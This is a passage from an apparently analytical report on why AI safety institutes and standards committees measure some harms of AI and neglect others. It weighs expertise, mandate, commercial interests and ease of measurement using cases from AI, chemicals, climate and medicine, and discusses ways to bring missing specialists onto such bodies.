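|---|---|---|
| Effect in mice | Heavier kidneys | More Th17 cells, a type of immune cell |
| Equivalent human dose, per kilogram per day | 609 micrograms | 8.2 nanograms |
| Safety factor | 150 | 50 |
| Tolerable intake, per kilogram per day | 4 micrograms | 0.2 nanograms |

The safety factor became smaller, so the whole reduction comes from changing the endpoint. Th17 cells contribute to inflammation and to some autoimmune diseases. EFSA had published beforehand a protocol for judging studies, and it did not reject a study simply because the laboratory had not followed Good Laboratory Practice. It reviewed more than 800 new studies and concluded that most Europeans were consuming far more than the new value.

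The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) formally objected that nobody had shown that this rise in Th17 cells makes animals or people ill. The BfR proposed 200 nanograms instead, based on harm to sperm production in animals. That is 1,000 times EFSA's figure but a twentieth of the 2015 one. Their objection is serious, because a change in cell counts is at best an early sign of harm. EFSA replied that an early sign may be the only warning available, and that it had found other effects that might occur at even lower doses.

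In December 2024, while the agencies still disagreed, the European Commission banned BPA from most materials that touch food, with an 18-month transition period for most products.

Adding an endocrinologist to the FDA's team in 2008 would have changed little as long as the team gave most weight to studies that few endocrinologists could afford to run. A rule on evidence can exclude a discipline even when its members are on the team. The Commission's demand for reproducible tests in AI standards may similarly exclude month-long trials with chatbot users, whoever sits on the committee.

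### Who writes the climate reports

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), exclusion takes a milder form, in which a discipline is included but has few members. In *Embed the Social Sciences in Climate Policy*, Victor (2015), a political scientist and IPCC author, counted the fifth assessment's senior authors by discipline. Almost two-thirds of the 35 who led the report on cutting emissions were economists, and Victor was the only political scientist. Social scientists made up less than a third of the 64 who led the report on impacts and adaptation, and about half of those social scientists were economists.

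The effect on content is harder to establish. *Physical and Economic Bias in Climate Change Research* (Bjurström and Polk, 2011) found that natural sciences dominated the references in an earlier IPCC assessment, and economics dominated the social science. But the IPCC reviews published research, so its references partly reflect what researchers had published. Governments also influence the text. In 2014, they edited the summary on emissions to remove graphs that grouped countries by income, and having more political scientists involved would be unlikely to have prevented this.

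Before the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report came out, Ford, Vanderbilt and Berrang-Ford found in *Authorship in IPCC AR5 and Its Implications for Content* (2012) that only nine of its 309 authors on impacts and adaptation had published on climate change and Indigenous peoples. They warned that coverage of the subject would suffer as a result. Ford and other colleagues checked the published report in *Including Indigenous Knowledge and Experience in IPCC Assessment Reports* (2016). It covered Indigenous peoples more than the previous assessment had, but the passages were short and general, and engaged little with Indigenous people's own knowledge.

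## Whether expertise, mandate, interests or ease of measurement explains the gaps

Missing expertise, mandate, commercial interests and ease of measurement could each explain why some harms of AI go unmeasured, but they predict different things.

If expertise matters, an institute that hires people from a new field should begin to measure new harms even if its instructions stay the same. If the mandate matters, what the institute measures should change when its instructions change, even if its staff don't. If commercial interests matter, the gaps should appear where measuring or fixing a harm would cost companies most. If ease of measurement matters, institutes in every country should first measure the harms that have quick automated tests, whoever works at them.

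### The predictions against the cases

In the table, "fits" means events went as the explanation predicts, "conflicts" means they went against it, and "unknown" means the public record doesn't show which.

| Case | Expertise | Mandate | Interests | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute hires behavioural scientists, then runs persuasion trials | Fits | Unknown | Unknown | Conflicts |
| UK institute gives up testing for bias | Conflicts | Fits | Unknown | Conflicts |
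| CAISI tests Chinese models for state narratives | Unknown | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Singapore moves from bias to data leakage | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fits |
| European Commission rejects ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act | Unknown | Fits | Conflicts | Unknown |
| European AI standards set no limit on energy use | Unknown | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Two groups of advisers disagree about soot in 2019 | Fits | Conflicts | Unknown | Conflicts |
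| Oximeter standard omits skin tone until 2026 | Conflicts | Unknown | Unknown | Conflicts |

These cases were chosen because enough public information exists about them, so they are not a random sample and adding up the columns would prove little. Mandate is still the best-supported explanation, mainly because of the UK AI Safety Institute's work on bias. The institute had only about two dozen researchers when it tested a language model for biased career advice. It is much larger now, so it probably didn't stop for lack of people who could run such a test. The test was also easy to automate. The argument for mandate is weakest on timing, because the institute may have dropped the subject before ministers narrowed its remit.

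The best evidence that expertise explains the gaps comes from the same institute. It recruited behavioural scientists early in 2024 and began its persuasion experiments that December, two months before the government changed the institute's remit. But the institute announced its work on societal impacts in the same month that it hired Summerfield to lead that work, so the plan may have led to the hiring.

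Ease of measurement poorly explains what institutes measure first. An experiment with 77,000 people is about as far from a quick automated test as a government body is likely to go. The AI Security Institute also runs uplift studies, which it compares to randomised trials, so it is willing to use slow methods for harms its mandate prioritises.

Ease of measurement better explains which tests become routine. The three harms that institutes test repeatedly (hacking, biological misuse and loss of control) all have tests that a computer can score, while no institute has yet repeated a persuasion trial on each new model. Outside the institutes, the measures used in AI ethics also cluster around a few principles and a limited set of well-established hazards, according to the review *Measuring What Matters* (2025). AI ethics has long attracted people who study social harms, so their presence in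 a field is not enough to spread its measurements evenly.

### How far commercial interests explain the gaps

Most of the evidence on interests concerns what companies ask for, not what institutes do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on proposals for outside bodies that would check AI developers, describes a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The risk would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The paper argues that basing evaluation on such criteria puts an agenda set by developers ahead of harms that are already common.

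A chatbot that made a million people dependent on it would not meet those criteria, because dependence is not one of the three dangers. The interests explanation predicts this omission. However, a company could sincerely believe that catastrophes matter most, and testing for them can also create work for the company. The UK institute's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards led to months of repairs.

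The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) provides some evidence on the other side. In May 2024, 11 of its 23 members worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. In *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), the committee nevertheless urged the US institute to treat safety as a broad subject that includes discrimination and effects on society. It asked for social scientists and humanities scholars as well as technical experts, and cited an estimate that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested only what a system could do. However, supporting broader research commits a company to little, and the same company might oppose a binding limit on any of these harms.

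For energy, the interests explanation is stronger, because difficulty can't explain why some developers now publish less than they used to.

### Mandates and staff shape each other

A staff list is weak evidence for any of these explanations because institutes hire to fit their mandates. The UK institute gained its criminal misuse team along with its new remit, so its experts on crime can't be the reason the government chose to focus on crime.

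Expertise can also shape the mandate. Experts inside an institute can advise the ministers who write its remit, as the UK institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister. If most such advisers trained in computing and security, their view of what is urgent could influence the mandate before recruitment began. A change of mandate might then result from expertise, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the government, as the table does.

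Dates would help to separate the effect of mandate from that of expertise. For each harm, a researcher would need to know when the institute received its instructions, hired its first specialist and ran its first test. The UK institute's job adverts and publications give some of these dates, but it doesn't publish when people from each discipline joined.

### What training changes among AI researchers

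One survey separates expertise from ease of measurement, although it covers researchers in general and not institute staff. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from different disciplines mostly agreed about how serious four risks were, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills, but differed more over how to study those risks.

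For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers (who study technology together with its users) rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than methods that didn't involve people. Technical researchers also favoured studies of people, but by 0.32 points less.

The survey also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 4, what had kept them from doing such studies. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, and neither differed significantly between disciplines. Uncertainty about methods did differ, averaging 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical ones. One interviewee had been unable to run a neuroscience study of people using AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

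Hiring psychologists would therefore remove one obstacle for an institute but leave the larger ones, time and money. The survey may overstate interest in studying people, because respondents volunteered for a survey on that subject. Most were also academics, who usually have smaller budgets than the UK institute.

### Experiments with expert panels

Ideally, researchers would test whether a committee's makeup changes its decisions by giving the same task to committees with different members. No one appears to have run this experiment on a safety institute, but medical researchers have come close with panels that judge treatments.

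Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, recruited 263 general practitioners (GPs) and 83 mental health professionals in England. They formed 20 groups, half with only GPs and half mixed. Everyone rated four treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome on a scale from 1 to 9, saw how their group had rated them, and rated them again. Most groups also met to discuss their differences.

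Profession made a larger difference than age or sex. For chronic fatigue, GPs initially rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did. Seeing the group's ratings brought people closer together. Someone who had started one point from the middle of the group moved about 0.3 points towards it. But people in mixed groups did not shift detectably more for or against the treatments than people in GP-only groups.

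Specialists may therefore change a panel's result more through their own ratings than by persuading colleagues. Standards working groups seek consensus instead of taking the median of private scores, so a lone psychologist in one would have to persuade the others or keep objecting.

*Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness* (1997) examined a panel of nine doctors who judged when to operate on a bulging section of the body's main artery. Across 782 situations, the vascular surgeons rated surgery 5.6 on average, and the other doctors rated it 4.3. The surgeons' ratings were close to their professional society's recommendations. The surgeons knew the operation best but also earned their living from it, so the difference could reflect expertise or financial interest.

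Research on breast cancer screening has the same difficulty. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (Raichand, Dunn and colleagues, 2017) graded 59 conclusions from 50 evidence reviews. Clinicians favoured screening in 12 of 19 conclusions (63%), compared with 13 of 40 (32%) for other authors, who mostly worked in public health, epidemiology or statistics. Authors who declared a relevant financial interest favoured it in six of eight conclusions, compared with 10 of 32 for those who declared none. Both profession and money seem to matter, but the numbers are too small to show how much each contributes.

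Raichand and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that is closer to the question about AI, because it links researchers' profession to whether they measured a harm at all. Researchers who worked in screening were less likely to count overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, or more likely to play it down. If people who work closely with AI are similar, a committee could have plenty of expertise in AI systems and still overlook those systems' effects on people.

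### The Canadian study of standards and accidental deaths

The best-known figures on who benefits from standards come from the Standards Council of Canada. Parkouda (2019), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, compared countries' participation in ISO's technical committees with the share of their deaths that were accidental. After controlling for wealth and schooling, 1% more participation was associated with 0.19% fewer accidental deaths. Parkouda (2020), in *When One Size Does Not Protect All*, repeated the analysis separately for men and women, using data from 99 countries.

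| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of deaths that were accidental, 2015 | 6.27% | 3.21% |
| Coefficient for ISO participation, 2015 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Coefficient for ISO participation, 2012 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Parkouda concludes that standards protect men but have no effect on women, and suggests this is because few women sit on standards committees and the committees lack expertise on how products affect men and women differently. *The Importance of Gender-Responsive Standards for Trade Policy* (2023) presents this finding as a challenge to the belief that standards are gender-neutral.

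The study doesn't support that strong a conclusion, because a result that is significant for men and not for women doesn't prove that the two differ, and Parkouda never tests the difference. The study gives enough detail for a rough test with the 2012 figures, where the standard errors work out to about 0.10 for men and 0.11 for women. The gap between the coefficients is about 1.1 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, and about 1.9 times if they are as closely correlated as men's and women's accidental deaths are across countries. Both are below the usual cutoff of 1.96, though the second is only slightly below it.

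The size of the effect is also doubtful. Parkouda reads the coefficient of −0.29 as a 0.29% fall in men's accidental deaths for each 1% rise in participation, or about 6,700 fewer deaths worldwide in 2015. But the table labels the coefficients "standardized", so they measure changes in standard deviations, not percentages. The printed standard errors also don't match the coefficients. For women, a coefficient of −0.13 with an error of 0.03 would be highly significant, yet the table marks it as not significant. The errors probably belong to unstandardised coefficients that the table leaves out. Estimating the men's coefficient from its error suggests a fall of about 0.06%, a fifth of the published figure.

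The study also controls only for wealth and schooling. Countries that join many ISO committees probably have stricter factory inspectors and safer roads too. Men die more often than women at work and on the roads, so these advantages could produce the same pattern even if every standard protected women and men equally.

The study's biggest problem for the question about expertise is that it counts the committees a country joins or observes, not the people on them. A country that sent only women would get the same score as one that sent only men. Parkouda acknowledges that nobody has tested whether having more women on technical committees leads to better standards.

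Individual standards are better evidence. Parkouda describes a handheld-tool standard that stresses the need for a strong grip to prevent kickback but doesn't specify whose grip. Canadian women aged 20 to 39 have an average grip strength of 28.4 kilograms, compared with 38.7 for men. By contrast, ISO's standard on operator space in earth-moving machines uses body measurements of men and women from three continents. Anyone with the right data could have noticed the gap in the tool standard, though a woman who had struggled with the tool might have noticed it sooner.

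### The case for specialist institutes

Safety institutes have good reason to employ mostly security specialists and technical researchers. Companies let institutes test unreleased models and probe safeguards in ways that few outsiders can. An institute would waste that access if it used its limited staff time on a test that any university could run on a public chatbot. *SAFE-Teen*, for example, needed clinicians and a few chatbots, but no government involvement.

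Testing for severe risks also requires unusual specialists. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and some of that knowledge is secret. Missing such a danger could kill thousands of people before anyone corrected the mistake. Discrimination, unfair business practices and unsafe medical products already have regulators with legal powers, trained inspectors and decades of case law. A safety institute that took on all of these subjects might do each badly.

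Expert opinion supports part of this argument. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody took further precautions. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to emotional dependence, ranked only 20th in severity.

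The same study also weakens the case for a narrow focus. Even assuming that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These were weapons (12%), cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the concentration of power (11%). No safety institute regularly tests for the last three. These figures are experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies, and $100 billion is a fairly low threshold for damage to the world economy. Still, an official who cited the study to justify testing for weapons would need another reason to leave out the other risks.

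The institutes' privileged access to AI companies is also a reason to hire epidemiologists. Universities can test public chatbots, but only the companies have the usage data that could show how many people become dependent on them and whether that number is rising. If any outsider could negotiate access to those data, it would probably be a government body the companies already trust with unreleased models.

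### Critics of the move from safety to security

When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, The Independent reported experts' concern that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". On this view, ministers created the gap by telling a capable institute to focus on other harms.

In the UK government announcement, Peter Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a letter to the UK Parliament, he added that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body, and listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks it would cover. "Security" therefore included harms to ordinary people as well as weapons and hostile states. Kyle also told MPs that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

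The first reply is hard to reconcile with an instruction not to focus on bias, unless the institute had already stopped its work on bias. The critics are right that the instruction made that work harder to restart. But the change of focus explains only some of the gaps, because neither the UK nor the US institute regularly tested for environmental damage or job losses before the change.

### Whether other regulators measure the remaining harms

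Kyle's last reply depends on whether someone else is measuring bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge funded useful projects to reduce bias in particular AI systems, but these projects are not a regular test of new models. The UK government has also published guidance warning that biased language models could affect hiring, medical diagnosis and legal proceedings. This guidance can help officials avoid the problem, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

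Some regulators inspect AI systems. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, audited makers of recruitment tools and reported in 2024 that some let recruiters filter out candidates by legally protected characteristics. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit has a defined indicator, and employers must publish a summary of the results, so it goes further than anything the safety institutes do on discrimination. But the requirement covers one use of AI in one city and sets no limit on how much selection rates may differ.

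Oversight is much weaker in criminal sentencing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica, not a regulator, found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. According to Rost, no national body monitors such tools across the states, and there is no systematic way to report their errors. Discrimination has been illegal for decades, but that did not lead anyone in government to measure it in these tools.

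Medicine comes closest to the division of labour that defenders of a narrow institute describe. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, and by early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. But none of them used generative AI, so a general chatbot that a teenager uses as a therapist can fall outside both the FDA's reviews and CAISI's tests. The Federal Trade Commission's questions to chatbot companies don't fill that gap, because the answers would describe the companies' own measurements.

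## Ways to bring in missing expertise and what they cost

When no other agency measures a harm, an institute or committee can still bring in people who know how to measure it, by reserving seats for them, paying them for research or working with the agency that employs them. Nobody seems to have compared these methods systematically, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and official accounts of how institutes and committees work.

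### Publishing members' disciplines

The cheapest step would be to publish each member's employer, field of training and, for consultants, their clients. Outsiders could then notice a gap in expertise in time to fill it. In the soot dispute, the dismissed experts used the EPA's own lists of fields to show that epidemiology was missing, but the agency did not bring their panel back.

The task group on inclusiveness in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, has already asked members about their nationality, gender and interests, and could easily add a question about training. According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have helped relevant groups to take part. The Commission could ask them to include a count of disciplines in that report.

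The Commission objects that it would first have to assess how disclosing the committee's members or documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. This concern is reasonable for drafts, since the standards bodies earn money from selling standards, but disclosing the committee members' professions seems unlikely to reduce sales. The European Ombudsman's suggestions on transparency don't bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

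### Rules on balance

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and the functions they perform, and generally requires open meetings and public records. The law applied to the EPA's clean air committee, but the committee still had no epidemiologist when it reviewed the soot limit in 2019. An agency can defend many different lists of members because "points of view" need not mean disciplines and the law sets no numbers.

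Lawsuits can also take too long to help. In April 2020, four months after the committee sent its advice on soot, a federal appeals court found that the EPA had not properly justified its 2017 rule excluding scientists who held its grants.

This law doesn't cover private standards bodies. Those accredited by the American National Standards Institute follow a different rule, under which no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 worked for corporations. If the same limit applied to those members, the committee could meet it by adding 19 people who don't work for corporations. All 19 could be computer scientists, so limiting each interest group's share may not bring in people from a missing discipline.

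Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards committees to have transparency and balance rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission objects that members of these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that requiring this on JTC 21 would exclude AI companies and their "much needed technical industry expertise".

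This would be a serious loss, because engineers who build these systems know which tests are feasible. But the Commission's 2016 rules for expert groups apply the conflict-of-interest test to people appointed in a personal capacity. Companies and associations can also be members, and their representatives openly speak for them. JTC 21 could make the same distinction. In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory mostly asked for disclosure of affiliations, consultants' clients and minutes, which would not remove anyone from the committee.

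Expert group rules don't guarantee balance either. The Commission has an expert group on digital standards, the European Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT Standardisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that the platform had very few civil society members, and that most of them came from organisations that already had EU-funded places in standards work.

### Publicly funded seats

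The table shows how much the EU pays each of the four organisations it funds to take part in standards work. The Commission's figures are yearly averages for all of each organisation's standards work, of which AI is only a part.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average EU support per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
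| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly observes |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions |

The money has clearly helped these organisations to take part, and two of them lead groups. But ECOS receives more than twice as much as the trade union confederation ETUC and does less on AI, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to where an organisation spends its time. If a specialist costs €90,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant pays for about four people, who have to cover subjects such as machinery and protective equipment as well as AI.

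The EU funds one organisation for each of the four interests, but patients, children and people who face discrimination are not among them. Groups concerned with these people can apply to join as unfunded "liaison" organisations, but they need member organisations in at least four CEN and CENELEC member countries. Fewer than a quarter of the relevant organisations that the Ada Lovelace Institute polled in 2022 met this condition. A European federation of psychologists' associations might meet it more easily than a small charity, so the rule is less of an obstacle to professions than to campaigners.

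Participation has improved since then. In 2022, interviewees could name only one liaison organisation on JTC 21. By February 2026, the Commission could name three other active civil society organisations: 5Rights (which works on children's rights online), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit. They may help the committee notice discrimination or harms to children, but the Commission doesn't say what they have changed in the drafts.

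### Time, skills and token seats

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed seven people with experience of standards work in spring 2022 and held a workshop for civil society groups that June. Most of the experts it approached declined. At the time, JTC 21 was less than a year old and had not yet received the Commission's formal request for standards. The interviews are therefore more useful for explaining how participation fails than for estimating how often it does.

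Time was the main obstacle. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours of work a month. A standard can take up to five years, which would total 120 to 600 hours. At €60 an hour, that would cost an organisation €7,200 to €36,000, before travel. Someone following six standards at their busiest stage would spend 60 hours a month on them, more than a third of a full-time job.

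Travel adds to this cost because the committee's full meetings are in person and move around Europe. Microsoft provided the venue in Dublin in February 2024, and a university hosted the next one in Bath, according to the European Commission (2025).

Experts also can't easily attend only when their subject comes up. A clinician may be needed for one clause and have nothing to add to the other 60 pages, but members who miss meetings lose credibility and, under some national rules, their standing. ETUC deals with this by emailing documents to national unions and collecting their comments, which allowed Mary Towers, an employment rights specialist at Britain's Trades Union Congress, to contribute when she had time.

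A lack of standards skills is harder to solve with money. Saint-Aubin doubted that ETUC could find enough people to hire even with a larger budget, because few trade unionists knew how standards work or wanted to learn. When Chiara Giovannini of ANEC asked a coalition of 15 civil society groups on AI policy how to reword ambiguous legal requirements, none replied. The Commission's 2026 reply still lists long procedures, cost and a lack of awareness and skills among the main difficulties. Writing down some of the expertise could help. In October 2025, ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects people's rights, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A checklist is easy to share, but it only covers the problems its writers thought of.

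Even people who attend every meeting may have little influence. Saint-Aubin found that ETUC's suggestions for a 60-page standard survived in one footnote. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. David Filip of Huawei, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said that industry members are also lucky to get one to three lines into a final text, so these examples do not prove tokenism.

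Giovannini's account of a household appliance standard is stronger evidence. ANEC brought evidence from specialists at burns hospitals that the usual surface temperatures were unsafe. Industry members preferred to write the existing temperatures into the standard, and Giovannini believes safer materials would have cost them more. The committee had the medical evidence it needed, so commercial interest explains the result better than missing expertise does. This is one participant's account, and the manufacturers may remember it differently.

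People from outside computing helped shape one standard on algorithmic bias. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY chaired the group writing it for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Members without a computing background suggested annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries, which Koene said the standard would otherwise have lacked. Members trained in social science led the effort to identify who might be affected, and found groups beyond those the law specifically protects. These members had joined while the group was still deciding what the standard should contain, which may be why they had more influence than people who comment late usually do.

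### Slower drafting and vaguer requirements

Agreement usually takes longer with more participants. Filip thought the benefits were worth the delay, but a committee with a legal deadline may decide otherwise. In October 2025, the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's standards asked JTC 21 to finish six badly delayed drafts in small groups open only to experts who were already active. The working groups would then see the results for information and final comments. This may well have been the fastest way to finish, but an epidemiologist who had just joined could not have helped write any of the six. ETUC reports that some members raised concerns, which the chair considered when planning how to carry out the decision.

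The board had also postponed new projects unconnected to the AI Act's standards until the committee had dealt with comments from the public enquiry, so a psychologist who proposed a standard for measuring dependence on chatbots would probably have had to wait.

Wider participation can also make a standard less precise. Adam Leon Smith, a British member of JTC 21, described an international committee that repeatedly discussed how to define fairness in a standard on bias, but eventually left the definition out because cultures understand fairness so differently. Singapore's bias test dealt with a similar problem by letting each country choose its own concerns, but a single international standard can't easily do this.

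Hiring software shows why it is so hard to agree on a number. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and the software picks ten people for interview. One committee member may want five men and five women, while another wants eight men and two women, to match the applicants. James Davenport, a computer scientist on JTC 21, pointed out that neither UK nor EU law specifies which rule to use. A committee can settle the argument by requiring companies to document whatever rule they use, which everyone can accept because it doesn't favor any rule.

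Experts in human rights or labour might not push for a precise limit either. Saint-Aubin preferred standards that require employers to negotiate with workers, since a uniform rule could leave workers in some countries worse off. Koene said JTC 21's members felt they had no right to set society's norms. Adding experts wouldn't give the committee that right, so the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the Commission set some requirements itself or create a benchmarking body to do so. The Commission said in 2026 that it was not planning to write its own specifications "at this stage", but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

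Adding experts at the final check may be cheaper. Giovannini described a standard for lift buttons, written mostly by representatives of five manufacturers, in which the colour contrast was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to cite it in the Official Journal because it did not meet accessibility requirements. For AI, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its research centre reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission describes their expertise as technical knowledge of AI and standards. The Commission could ask a psychologist or a public health specialist to join such a review for a few weeks, which would cost far less than five years of committee meetings. But reviewers can only judge a standard against what the law requires, so they couldn't reject it for leaving out a harm the law doesn't cover.

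### Grants to outside researchers

A safety institute can pay for expertise it doesn't want to employ permanently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the services and institutions that use AI. Over 150 outside reviewers helped cut more than 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute made the final choice.

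The projects cover broader subjects than the institute's tests of models do. They include training for trade union members on the risks of AI, the effect of automation on operators' skills, the use of language models in hospitals, AI in judicial decisions, disinformation during emergencies and the privacy risks of wearable devices. Several others are closer to computer science, such as those on how AI agents cooperate and compete. None of the 20 titles mentions children, discrimination or emotional dependence, although a project may cover more than its title suggests.

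The projects had 12 months to produce results. The institute does not appear to have published an overall evaluation, so it is unclear whether any of them led to a new test or indicator. A grant can end with a journal article that nobody at the institute uses, especially if no one there is responsible for turning the findings into a regular measurement.

The grants could cost at most £4 million in total. The UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from all its partners and had chosen 60 projects. The two programmes have different funders and purposes, but comparing them gives some idea of how much money is available for each kind of work.

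Private donors also fill gaps in expertise. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that the UK and US institutes and the EU's AI Office need outside expertise even to carry out their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to help regulators test for the right risks. Such money can arrive quickly, but it lets the donor influence which risks are considered worth testing for.

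### Joint work with other agencies

Health, labour and consumer agencies employ many of the specialists that safety institutes lack, and some of these agencies have legal powers to collect data. The UK institute could work with the National Health Service to decide which signs of dependence or delusion to test for, much as its cyber team already works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

One of the systemic safety grants comes close to this arrangement. The research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, received it with a partner for a project on AI in hazardous industries. The regulator's inspectors know how accidents happen in these industries, which an AI specialist would take years to learn. But the project covers only one group of workplaces and runs for a limited time.

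Standards bodies can also form joint groups. SC 42, the international AI committee, has one for health care, which was planning projects on bias in health care organisations and on evaluating the safety and reliability of generative AI. ETUC's newsletter describes the group but doesn't give its members' professions. Health informatics specialists may be clinicians, or they may be software engineers who work on hospital records.

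A joint project between two agencies mostly takes staff time and negotiation. They have to agree on who pays, who may see confidential models or patients' records, and who publishes the results. A health agency may reasonably prefer to have its epidemiologists work on a current outbreak. A joint project is probably easiest to arrange when the harm falls within both agencies' mandates.

### Monitoring after release

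Monitoring can reveal harms that nobody on the committee predicted, so it depends less on having the right experts at the start. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and in autumn 2025 the Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting form. SC 42 is writing a framework for reporting AI incidents. One of the UK's systemic safety grants went to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating such incidents and learning from them.

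Someone still has to design the form. If it has fields for deaths and injuries but none for months of worsening isolation, investigators will learn little about dependence. The Commission's form is also for high-risk systems, which usually don't include companion chatbots.

Monitoring needs specialists to interpret the reports as well. Suppose clinics report 60 people harmed by a chatbot and the company identifies 80, with 12 people on both lists. Counting each person once gives 128. Epidemiologists often use the overlap to estimate how many cases both sources missed. The company found 12 of the clinics' 60 cases, or one in five. If it found the same share of all cases, the total would be about 400. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a person more likely to appear on the other. If the company learned of some cases from the clinics, the true number would probably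 be higher than 400.

To make this estimate, the clinics and the company would have to match their records. They would need a lawful way to share sensitive data about people who may not want their chatbot provider to know they are ill.
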